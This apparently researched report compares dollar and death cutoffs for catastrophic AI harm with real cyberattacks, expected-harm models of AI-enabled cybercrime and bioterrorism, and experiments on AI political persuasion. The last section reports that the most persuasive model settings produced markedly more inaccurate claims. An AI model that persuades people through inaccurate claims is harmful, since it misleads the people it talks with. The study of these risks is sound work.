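Cyberattacks are common, so researchers can compare the dollar cutoffs with real losses, which they can rarely do for biological attacks. Most cyberattacks cost far less than these cutoffs, even when they hit physical operations. The security company Claroty commissioned a survey of 2,000 leaders at organisations whose computers control physical equipment. *OT Cyberattacks Cost About $1 Million* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 58% said an attack had hit their operations in the past year, and that the average loss was $1.04 million, about a thousandth of California's $1 billion cutoff.

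Many famous attacks have also cost less than the cutoff. In 2020, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reviewed cost estimates for large incidents. The costliest it found were the hacks of the US Office of Personnel Management ($760 million) and the health insurer Anthem ($376 million), according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026). So attacks on infrastructure don't readily pass a dollar cutoff, although a few attacks have cost several billion dollars.

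### The costliest incidents

In 2017 Russia released NotPetya, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that wiped the disks of the computers it infected. Russia aimed it at Ukraine, but it also crippled companies elsewhere, including the shipping firm Maersk. Crosignani and colleagues (2023) made the best estimate of its cost. They added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight firms outside Ukraine. They then compared companies in those firms' supply chains with similar companies that had no such connection, and attributed a further $7.3 billion drop in revenue to the attack.

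The resulting $9.1 billion could be too high, because rivals probably picked up some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out governments and every Ukrainian company, though Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections. Halstead and Righetti settle on roughly $10 billion. They put less trust in a cruder calculation, which starts from a Ukrainian minister's claim about the cost to Ukraine and gives $2.6 billion.

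In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of US medical claims. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom and reported that the attack cost it about $3.1 billion that year. The $3.1 billion leaves out the losses of hospitals and doctors who went weeks without payment.

The 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut factories for over a month. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that classifies cyber incidents, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion (Hallam 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*). Its modelled range was £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. Computer Weekly reported that the attack harmed more than 5,000 other organisations.

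It is too early to name the most costly attack of 2026. The April breach of Canvas, an education platform, exposed the most records of any attack in the first half of the year. According to *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026), the attackers claimed to have data on 275 million people, while public filings confirm about 18,400. Neither figure is much help in estimating the cost in dollars.

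Accidents can be just as expensive. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft suffered $5.4 billion in direct losses. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reported that a series of technology outages, including a global one at Microsoft, had cost the United States more than $6 billion.

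| Incident | Estimated loss | Known deaths | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | None confirmed | Halstead and Righetti, mainly from Crosignani and colleagues |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.1 billion | No accepted estimate | UnitedHealth's accounts |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion) | None reported | Cyber Monitoring Centre |
| Canvas, 2026 (largest by records in the first half) | No established total | None reported | None |
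| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 (accident) | $5.4 billion | No accepted estimate | Parametrix, for Fortune 500 companies only |

CrowdStrike's faulty update involved no hacking, but it caused about twice as much financial damage as the Jaguar Land Rover attack. The size of a loss depends heavily on how many organisations rely on the same software or supplier, so it is a poor measure of how skilled an attacker has to be.

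### Property damage, lost business and ransom

California counts property damage, but most of the losses in these incidents were of other kinds. Lost manufacturing output made up most of the Jaguar Land Rover estimate, according to BusinessCloud. The Cyber Monitoring Centre also counts the costs of incident response, rebuilding computer systems and disruption to suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. The estimate leaves out any ransom, ITPro notes.

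NotPetya did about $10 billion in economic damage, but it might not meet California's $1 billion cutoff for property damage. It infected about 664,000 computers. If every one had needed replacing, at the $500 that Halstead and Righetti assume for a new machine, the hardware would have cost $332 million. The attack would then meet the cutoff only if the erased data were worth about another $668 million, and nobody has a reliable way to price that data.

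The table below splits each loss as far as the estimates allow. The last two columns compare each loss with the same $1 billion limit, counting only property damage in the first and all economic damage in the second.

| Incident | Property damage | Lost business | Response costs | Ransom | Passes on property? | Passes on economic damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Up to about $0.3 billion in hardware, plus data | Most of the total, including $7.3 billion in supply chains | Part of the $1.8 billion in direct losses | Negligible | Uncertain | Yes |
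| Change Healthcare | Not separated | About $0.9 billion | About $2.2 billion | $22 million | Doubtful | Yes |
| Jaguar Land Rover | Not separated | Most of the total | Included, not separated | Left out | Probably not | Yes |
| Canvas | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| CrowdStrike outage | Probably small | Not separated | Not separated | None | Probably not | Yes, by size, though no attack took place |

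Ransoms are a small part of these losses, although they get a lot of attention. The ransom paid in the Change Healthcare attack was less than 1% of the cost UnitedHealth reported. Legal and security bills can be far larger. CSIS's *Who Pays?* lists the costs of a data breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, as $221.5 million in the short term, $575 million to $700 million in legal settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. These costs add up to at least $1.8 billion, but more than half of that went to better security.

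Some attacks do damage property. In October 2026, hackers forced refrigerators to shut down in some 150 to 200 Intermarché shops and almost 100 Coopérative U shops in France. Prosecutors indicated that the attack had also started fires, according to *French supermarket chains say cyberattack forced refrigerator shutdown* (Digital Journal, 2026). Earlier in the year, an Iran-linked group wiped data at the medical technology company Stryker (Alspach, 2026, *10 Major Cyberattacks And Data Breaches In 2026 (So Far)*). But the property rule may be becoming a worse fit. *Attacks on US firms have moved from stealing data to stopping production* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a shift towards lost production, the kind of loss that a property-only rule has most trouble counting.

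### What it would take to reach hundreds of billions

None of these incidents comes close to the cutoff in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. NotPetya would have had to do about 20 times as much damage to reach even $200 billion.

Halstead and Righetti tried to work out whether a worm could do that. They began with WannaCry, another worm from 2017, which encrypted files and probably cost between $1 billion and $4 billion. WannaCry checked whether a certain gibberish web address existed and stopped encrypting files if it did. A researcher registered the address about seven hours into the attack, when the worm had infected some 230,000 computers and the number was doubling every 1.2 hours. In a simple model, eight more hours of doubling would have led to 24 million infections and $210 billion in damage. In the same model, 13 more hours instead of eight would have left the worm with no vulnerable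 computers to infect and brought the damage to $3.9 trillion.

Halstead and Righetti don't believe the upper figures, because defenders would have disconnected their systems and the worm would have spread more slowly as it ran out of new targets. Damage also doesn't rise in proportion to infections. If a company has to close when a tenth of its computers fail, the failure of the rest adds much less to its losses. They conclude that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms could have done damage on the order of $100 billion, though better security may have reduced the risk since.

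In 2019, the insurance market Lloyd's estimated similar losses, from $85 billion to $193 billion, in three scenarios for a worm that spreads by email. In the worst scenario, lost output and consumption, including knock-on effects, came to about $172 billion, clean-up to $18 billion and extortion to $2 billion. This attack would fall just short of a $200 billion cutoff for economic damage. The clean-up bill alone would exceed California's limit if a court accepted it as property damage.

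An attack on the power grid is the other standard scenario. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the research organisation GovAI, estimates that $100 billion in damage would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for about a week. That is roughly 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused. Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge modelled a blackout affecting 93 million people and estimated losses of up to $1 trillion, according to Insurance Journal. Much of the gap between the two estimates presumably comes from how long the power stays off and which knock-on losses the modellers include.

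GovAI's report also argues that the $100 billion scenario is a bad trigger for costly safeguards. The attackers' main difficulty would be coordinating attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, so their success wouldn't depend on any single technical skill. An AI model that let less capable groups do this would probably create worse dangers elsewhere first. The report suggests that $10 billion attacks, which look much easier, may be a more useful basis for capability thresholds. That argument is a serious problem for OpenAI's cyber cutoff of hundreds of billions of dollars, because evaluators have to imagine an operation so large that testing any one hacking skill reveals little about it.

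### How much cybercrime costs in a year

The FBI received nearly 860,000 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The central estimate is about 30 times the losses reported to the FBI.

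The two figures measure different things. The FBI's figure covers mostly American victims, only those who complained, and apparently only money they lost directly. Lukosiute and colleagues turn it into a world total by multiplying it by 10, assuming that victims report a tenth of losses, and then by 3.8, the ratio of the world economy to the American one. The result is $631 billion. But the reporting rate is poorly known, and if victims reported 90% of losses instead, the total would be only about $70 billion.

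Lukosiute and colleagues prefer surveys, which ask a random sample of people or businesses whether they have been victims and so don't rely on complaints. Their $500 billion total consists of about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in direct and response costs for businesses and other organisations, and $100 billion in defence spending.

The business estimate comes from a British government survey. In it, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year, 16% of those suffered a bad outcome, and the worst incident cost them £8,260 on average. Multiplying these gives about $726 for every business in the country. Lukosiute and colleagues then:

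- triple the figure to allow for each victim's other incidents
- multiply by 1.4 million British businesses
- multiply by 1.8 to include the public sector
- multiply by about 32 to scale from the British economy to the world's

The product is closer to $180 billion than $200 billion, but the rounding matters much less than the judgement to triple the cost of the worst incident. The total for businesses would be about $60 billion if the worst incident were a victim's only cost, and about $1.2 trillion if all of the roughly 20 attacks that an affected business reports in a year were as bad as the worst. Lukosiute and colleagues think the truth is closer to the first case.

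Surveys also tend to miss the largest losses. Fewer than 80 of the businesses that gave cost data here had 250 or more employees. Before the adjustment for the public sector, the method implies that British businesses lose about $3 billion a year, hardly more than the estimated cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack alone. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the Jaguar estimate includes a lot of lost output that Lukosiute and colleagues try to exclude. Still, a random sample would be very unlikely to include a victim of that size.

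Insurance claims show actual bills, but only from customers who bought cover and made a claim. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) describes a study of 69,683 claims for incidents between 2019 and 2025. Half the claims from large companies exceeded about $283,000, and the top 2.5% exceeded $22 million. Cyberwrite, which sells risk models to insurers, compared 26 major incidents with that $22 million figure and found losses up to 140 times as high. The company has an interest in persuading firms to buy more cover, but claims do understate the largest losses. In Claroty's survey, only 23% of respondents listed an insurance claim among the results of their most significant incident.

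The widest range of dollar totals comes from three models that the research organisation RAND published in 2018, which gave $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two estimate what attackers could destroy, regardless of how likely they are to try. RAND acknowledges that the second treats every asset as exposed, even a cornfield. The third takes the share of revenue lost in about 900 unusually bad recorded incidents and applies it to whole industries. Lukosiute and colleagues sensibly treat all three totals as theoretical limits rather than estimates of real losses.

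The most famous figure, Cybersecurity Ventures' forecast that cybercrime would cost $10.5 trillion a year by 2025, is even less well supported. Cybercrime Magazine's *The Cascading Economic Ripple Effects Of Cybercrime* (2026) acknowledges that the forecast still circulates widely. An answer to the forum question *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year?* traced a similar $8 trillion figure to an industry report that did not specify which costs it included. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that many headline estimates may be inflated because security companies benefit from large numbers.

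Careful estimates disagree too. NIST, the US standards agency, published a range of $167.9 billion to $770 billion for American businesses in 2016, extrapolated from a 2005 survey. The German industry association Bitkom puts German losses from data theft, espionage and sabotage at €211 billion to €270.8 billion. Even the lower figure is close to half of the $500 billion estimate for the whole world, so the two can't be measuring the same thing. *German Cyber Attack Losses Now Come With A Range* (Hinton, 2026) explains that Bitkom switched from a single number to a range because the share of firms that could confirm an attack with certainty fell from 87% to 67% in a year. Totals also differ because some leave out fraud and others consist mostly of it. UNICRI's *Tracking the unseen* (2026) cites an estimate of $442 billion a year for scams alone.

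The $500 billion figure is still the best available guide to the scale of cyber harm, but it doesn't fit California's definition. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the figure includes spending on defence, which is not damage. It also adds up a year of incidents, while the law considers one incident at a time. Even an attack the size of NotPetya every year would account for only about 2% of the total. AI could add $100 billion a year by making ordinary cybercrime 20% more costly without any single attack passing the law's cutoff, and the estimates are too rough to show the rise directly.

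### Deaths from cyberattacks

Cyberattacks also kill people, mainly by disrupting hospitals. The strongest evidence comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023), which combined a record of ransomware attacks on US hospitals with claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mostly covers people over 65. The researchers compared hospitals under attack with others. In the first week, attacked hospitals treated roughly a fifth fewer patients. For patients already in hospital when the attack began, the chance of dying there rose from about three in 100 to four in 100. The researchers estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

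The true number is probably higher, since the study doesn't cover younger patients or people who died elsewhere after their ambulances were diverted from the attacked hospital. However, Ghafur and colleagues (2019) found fewer admissions but no difference in mortality at English hospitals during WannaCry. The attack lasted only a few days, so a modest rise in deaths would be hard to detect.

Individual deaths are difficult to attribute to cyberattacks. In 2020 a woman died after a ransomware attack in Düsseldorf forced her ambulance to go to another city, but German prosecutors concluded that she would probably have died anyway. In 2025, however, a London hospital trust confirmed that a long wait for a blood test, caused by the 2024 attack on the laboratory company Synnovis, had contributed to a patient's death.

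These deaths rarely enter the count, partly because a death certificate normally records the illness, so an attack's effect shows up only in statistics covering many patients. Researchers who estimate costs also tend to leave deaths out. Lukosiute and colleagues list death as an indirect cost of cybercrime but exclude all indirect costs because they are hard to measure, and Halstead and Righetti consider only economic damage. The cutoffs then exclude most of the deaths that remain. The range of the Medicare estimate includes California's limit of 50 people, but those deaths came from many separate attacks over six years, and each attack would count as its own incident. Cyber harm is therefore measured in dollars partly out of habit, and the available data reinforce that habit. A worm that shut down hundreds of hospitals at once might well meet a cutoff for deaths before anyone had totaled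 the financial damage.

### What cyber evaluations measure

Cyber evaluators test whether a model can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them and move through a network towards a goal. They don't measure harm in dollars. One of the more realistic tests is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model attacks from beginning to end. Anterola and colleagues use results from a range that imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. The number of steps matters because one failure can stop an attack. A model with a 95% chance of completing each of 32 necessary steps would complete all of them about 19% of the time.

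Every model starts on the range with the same initial access, which makes scores comparable but means they don't measure the ability to break in. Anterola and colleagues consider the range the best public proxy for autonomous attack ability, but not an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. Converting a score into dollars requires assumptions about who would use the model, which targets they would choose and how quickly defenders would respond.

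A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said in August 2026 that Astra might have reached the threshold, as Constantin reported, and concluded in September that it had. The threshold concerns only what a model can do, so OpenAI could conclude this without estimating what an attack would cost.

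## Comparing biology and cyber by expected yearly harm

Companies use capability thresholds to decide when to add safeguards, but the thresholds don't measure how much harm those safeguards might prevent. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to estimate that harm so that outsiders could put different companies' thresholds on one scale. The thresholds are hard to compare because companies word them differently. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", while OpenAI's describe what a model can do, so a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped the cyber category from its policy in February 2026.

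### The formula

For each type of attack, the researchers multiply three terms:

Expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They do this for a world without AI and a world with it, subtract the first result from the second, and add up the differences across all types of attack to get the harm that AI adds in a year. They multiply this total by a number for how openly the developer releases the model. The number is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's online service. It is 2 if anyone can download the model, because users can then remove its safeguards, and close to zero if only the developer's staff have access.

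Murray, Barrett and colleagues had set out the same approach seven months earlier in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They argue that numbers are easier to prove wrong than words like "significantly". If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply cyber damage by ten and yearly losses barely change, the modellers know they made a mistake. The unit depends on the domain, and the paper uses dollars for cyber.

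A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), gives a simple example in which ten ransomware groups each attempt 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $0.8 million in damage, for a total of about $102 million a year. The researchers could check the inputs against what criminals earn. The ransoms would bring each member of a ten-person group about $210,000 a year before costs, which the researchers considered plausible, though low compared with what one known ransomware criminal made.

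### The cyber estimate

Anterola and colleagues start from the estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and divide that sum among ten types of attack. They then estimate how much harm Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add if anyone could use it online. The table combines the four most sophisticated types of attack in one row.

| Type of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Attempts added by AI | Success rate of added attempts | Harm per success | Yearly harm added by AI |
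|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | $80 billion | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | $40 billion | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud and similar deception | $85 billion | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller businesses | $55 billion | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | $100 billion | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
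| Data theft from large companies | $50 billion | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four most sophisticated types | $90 billion | About 160 | 0.1% to 1% | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | | | | $67.9 billion |

The first four rows are common, mostly low-skill crime, and they account for $49.65 billion of the $67.9 billion.

The researchers warn that most of these inputs are their own priors, or starting guesses not derived from data. They chose the rows so that the harm without AI would add up to $500 billion. The dominance of low-skill crime is therefore an assumption rather than a finding.

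The baseline's guesses for the two most damaging types of attack look wrong. It assumes about six successes a year at $3 billion each and one at $10 billion. Known attacks on that scale are far rarer. The researchers could have moved this roughly $30 billion a year to other rows without changing the total, but the error matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know about catastrophes.

The calculation also leaves out the better results that existing criminals would get by using the same model, because it counts only the new attempts that AI makes possible. If the 80 million phishing attempts that happen anyway also succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, phishing alone would cost another $16 billion a year.

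The dollar total depends little on whether a model can take over a corporate network, because only the two rows about large companies use a measured ability. Their 60% success rate comes from the 32-step cyber range, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts. A model that never completed the range would still add $49.9 billion a year by this method, because the estimates for low-skill crime would stay the same. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed it in two of ten attempts, would add $55.9 billion.

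The researchers also multiplied expert estimates for each phase of such an attack and got a success rate of 8.4%, about a seventh of the range result. They acknowledge the conflict but don't resolve it. With the lower rate, the two large-company rows would fall from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

Their proposed threshold doesn't use the dollar estimate, so it avoids these problems. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the range within a fixed computing budget, with enough trials to rule out a success rate of zero. They say this threshold would stand even if the harm figures changed.

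**Defensive uses of AI.** The central estimate gives no credit for AI that filters phishing emails or patches software. The researchers tested how much this matters by assuming that defenders prevent part of the added low-skill crime:

| Share of added low-skill harm prevented | Total harm added per year |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
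| All | $18.25 billion |

They conclude that public access would add more than $1 billion a year even if defenders stopped all the extra low-skill crime. The conclusion also holds if the world's baseline loss is $100 billion instead of $500 billion, which lowers the estimate to $13.6 billion. But they vary these assumptions separately. If defenders stopped all the extra low-skill crime, the baseline were $100 billion and the 8.4% success rate were right, the added harm would be only about $0.55 billion. This combination may be unlikely, but it weakens the conclusion.

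The estimate depends even more on who can use the model. It doubles to $135.8 billion if anyone can download the model, and falls to $39.3 billion with safety filters and to $0.32 billion if only vetted customers have access. To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The researchers cite no source for the multipliers behind these figures and present them as targets for an auditor to check, since no one has shown that vetting customers reduces misuse by that much.

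### Yearly totals and single incidents

The $67.9 billion figure adds up millions of crimes over a year, but California's $1 billion cutoff applies to one incident, so the figure doesn't show that the model exceeds the cutoff. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion only as a rough reference point and say that exceeding it in a year doesn't mean any incident would meet the law's definition.

Their own inputs show how much the two measures differ. Only two of the ten types of attack cost more than $1 billion per success on average, and AI adds about $10 million a year to the harm from those two, around 0.01% of the total harm it adds. The true qualifying share is probably higher, since some attacks of the other eight types would cost far more than their average.

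The two measures can also differ in the other direction. If a model created a 1% chance each year of a $2 billion attack, California's law could cover that risk even though the expected harm would be $20 million a year, far below $1 billion.

A yearly cutoff of $1 billion would also be very low for cyber. Lukosiute and colleagues updated their report in March 2026 to work out how much AI would have to help criminals before damage rose by $1 billion or $10 billion. On their central estimate of $500 billion in yearly damage, $1 billion is an increase of just 0.2%, which almost any tool that makes criminals more productive could cause.

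A single-incident cutoff is most naturally compared with the chance of at least one incident above it. Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters, 17 to 21 in each round, about the chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026. The median estimate roughly tripled when respondents considered a world in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop the kind of exploit used in the 2017 worms.

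In the report's risk model, the added expected damage from the first major worm attack is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. This is 100 to 1,000 times the $10 million that Anterola and colleagues' inputs give for their two most damaging types of attack. Part of the gap comes from different assumptions about the AI, since Halstead and Righetti consider a downloadable model without safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that a downloadable model as capable as Mythos would meet their condition. The two estimates differ most on the events that the law covers.

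Halstead and Righetti also asked respondents directly about total damage, without splitting it into components. A commenter on the forum post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* had guessed that this would work better than having experts estimate separate steps. In the worm survey, both methods produced estimates of a severalfold increase in risk. That agreement is mildly reassuring, although the same small group supplied much of the evidence for each.

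### Why biology gets no total

For biology, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but count harm in casualties, which they call "the natural unit for bio". They give no value for the number of attempts or the harm per success. They examine only the chance of success, which they split into six stages from planning an attack to evading detection, but they give no overall figure for it.

The chances of passing each stage multiply, as with the steps of a cyberattack. AI helps most with stages that depend on information. The researchers suggest that the physical and practical stages could keep the overall chance very low even if AI made the others easy, though they expect automation to weaken those barriers. Some stages also have several routes, so an estimate that considers only one would be too low.

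A low chance of success isn't very reassuring when the possible harm is huge. If AI raised the chance from one in a million to one in 100,000, success would still be very unlikely, but the expected number of deaths would be ten times as high.

The researchers say they would need a biological equivalent of the cyber range, which doesn't yet exist. It would be a test that covers the whole attack, that independent groups have validated and that the best models haven't already mastered. Anthropic's uplift trials with experts come closest, but outsiders can't repeat them. The researchers would also need experts to estimate the chance of passing each stage with and without AI, using a method that all the companies accept. With those estimates, they could set a threshold at, for example, a doubling of the chance of success, provided the gain came from the physical and practical stages.

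The researchers had a $500 billion baseline for cyber harm that they could divide up, although they had to guess the parts. Biology has no such total because attacks are so rare, and counting their harm in dollars instead of deaths would not provide one.

Expected harm can still be estimated when evidence is lacking. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates every term for one scenario, in which an individual or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. It supposes that AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory and also helps attackers plan. Under these assumptions, the estimated chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion.

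The 90% range for the higher death figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000. The six subject experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave a median estimate of 8,000 deaths a year. Both Righetti and Anterola et al. had to rely on judgement, but they differ in how much guesswork they will accept in a published estimate. Anterola et al. accepted a lot for cyber, where the multipliers for release conditions have no source, and much less for biology.

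The estimates of expected yearly harm are $100 billion for biology and $67.9 billion for cyber. They are far too uncertain to rank, and they assume different AI abilities, but comparing them is still useful because totals of similar size come from very different events. Nearly all of the biological total comes from a small chance of an event that could kill millions, which would pass any of the cutoffs in law or company policy, while nearly all of the cyber total comes from crimes that would pass none of them. A rule based on harm from a single incident therefore gives biology much more weight than cyber, even if their expected yearly harm is about the same.

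### Fifty deaths and a pandemic

Company thresholds for biology are also much higher than California's cutoff of 50 people. Anthropic's higher biological threshold concerns weapons whose damage could go "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". A test designed around such a pandemic could miss a model that helps someone carry out an attack that kills 60 people, even though the law covers an attack of that size.

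Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed biological threshold would have this weakness. They focus on mass-casualty attacks because the companies' own thresholds do, which makes their method useful for comparing companies. But a company could pass the comparison and still overlook risks that California expects it to assess.

### What the formula would need for persuasion

Anterola and colleagues consider only the three risk categories that the main companies track, which don't include persuasion. Yet about half of their cyber total, $34.2 billion a year, comes from phishing and business email fraud, which both work by manipulating someone into handing over a password or making a payment. The formula can include manipulation that ends in theft because the victim loses a sum of money.

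The third category, AI that speeds up AI research, has a threshold but no unit of harm. The researchers say that modelling the harm isn't feasible, so they measure the speed of progress instead. A model would cross the threshold if progress, measured by a combined index of test scores, were at least five times as fast as the earlier trend over at least three months. They calculate that progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times as fast. They could in principle have set a similar threshold for persuasion, based on a measured ability rather than an estimate of harm.

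To estimate expected harm from political persuasion, researchers would first have to define an attempt. An attempt could be one message, one conversation or a whole campaign, so the yearly count could be anywhere from billions to perhaps a few hundred. Researchers would also need to know how many attempts would happen without AI.

The chance of success is the easiest term to study. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India. The researchers measured how people's beliefs and behaviour on public policy, finance and health changed after a conversation with an AI model, compared with a baseline condition. Researchers can use such experiments to measure how often a conversation changes someone's mind, but not to work out how often a campaign changes an election result.

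Harm per success is the hardest term to estimate. A changed opinion isn't always harmful, and the damage from a changed vote depends on how other people vote. Changing ten thousand votes can decide a close election but makes no difference in a landslide. Multiplying the number of successes by an average harm works reasonably well for stolen passwords, because the second theft does about as much harm as the first. This method could be badly wrong for elections, because nearly all the harm may come from the few votes that change the winner.

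Murray and colleagues designed their method to cover harmful manipulation, but they don't claim that it works for diffuse risks whose effects build up over time. The method fits scams well, but it probably doesn't fit a slow loss of trust in elections.

Researchers might not need to measure all of these risks in one unit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that good practice calls for comparable scales, not necessarily a single value, and warns against adopting simplified risk scores too early. A published estimate of votes changed, with its uncertainty, would be more useful than a dollar figure that depends on an arbitrary price per vote.

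### Pricing disasters in advance

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government describe hypothetical AI disasters and have insurers calculate the losses, as a way to estimate harm per success for events that have never happened.

The Treasury already does this for terrorism. After the September 11 attacks, Congress created a programme in which the government shares extreme terrorism losses with insurers. Each year, the Treasury publishes a detailed scenario, and insurers must estimate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane destroys data centres in Virginia and a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider. It gives the crash coordinates and assumes that cloud service returns within a week. Estimated losses from an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants,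 came to more than $240 billion.

Only small insurers are exempt, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, so a version for AI could be cheap. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues had developed the theory in *Dark Speculation* (2025). They argue that the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic AI harm is that analysts haven't thought of many possible events, and that people tend to expect future disasters to resemble past ones. Writing new scenarios every year would help with both problems.

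The exercise would estimate the loss from one event, which can be compared directly with California's cutoff. But it would supply only one of the formula's three terms, because insurers would calculate what a disaster costs if it happens, not how many people would attempt it or how often they would succeed. The essay argues that underwriting discipline would give less weight to the least plausible disasters. That is doubtful if the Treasury chooses the scenario and asks only about losses.

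The essay acknowledges that AI disasters could be global and set off further disasters, which would make them harder to price than a bomb in one city. Insurers may also have less reason to develop the expertise if they stop covering AI. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants the government to counter the trend away from such coverage.

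The proposal could still improve some guesses about biology and cyber, because insurers have experience with property claims, interrupted business and disability. If the Treasury wrote a scenario about a stolen election, insurers could estimate the cost of riots or closed businesses, but they have no policies or past claims they could use to price the loss of a fair vote.

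## How experiments measure AI persuasion of individuals

Researchers can measure how far a conversation with an AI model moves people's opinions. They usually report an attitude shift, which is the average change in stated opinion that a message causes compared with a control group, in percentage points.

### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Their design is typical:

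1. Each participant rates their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. A computer randomly assigns them either to a text conversation with a model, which has instructions to argue for a fixed position, or to a control group that has no such conversation.
3. Everyone rates the statement again.
4. The researchers subtract the control group's average final rating from the other group's.
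5. In some studies, they ask again weeks or months later to see how much of the difference remains.

If the control group ends at 50 on average and the other group at 59, the attitude shift is nine points. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so the conversation is the likely cause of the difference. The first rating makes the estimate more precise and shows who disagreed at first.

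A nine-point shift is the average change in how strongly people agree with a statement, not the share of people who changed sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 29 still disagrees, while someone who moves from 46 to 55 has switched. The same average could also come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot. Other studies report the change in the share of people who support a policy, also in percentage points, so similar figures may measure different things.

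### Information and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues and gave them different instructions on how to persuade. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model about the participant added less than half a point. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, apparently because of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

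The most persuasive settings also tended to produce the least accurate claims. The researchers used a model with web search to check more than 466,000 claims and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when GPT-4o was told to supply facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

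The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift attitudes by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition.

Models don't seem to persuade people by lying. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly. A developer or campaign that trains a model only to persuade could therefore make it less truthful without intending to.

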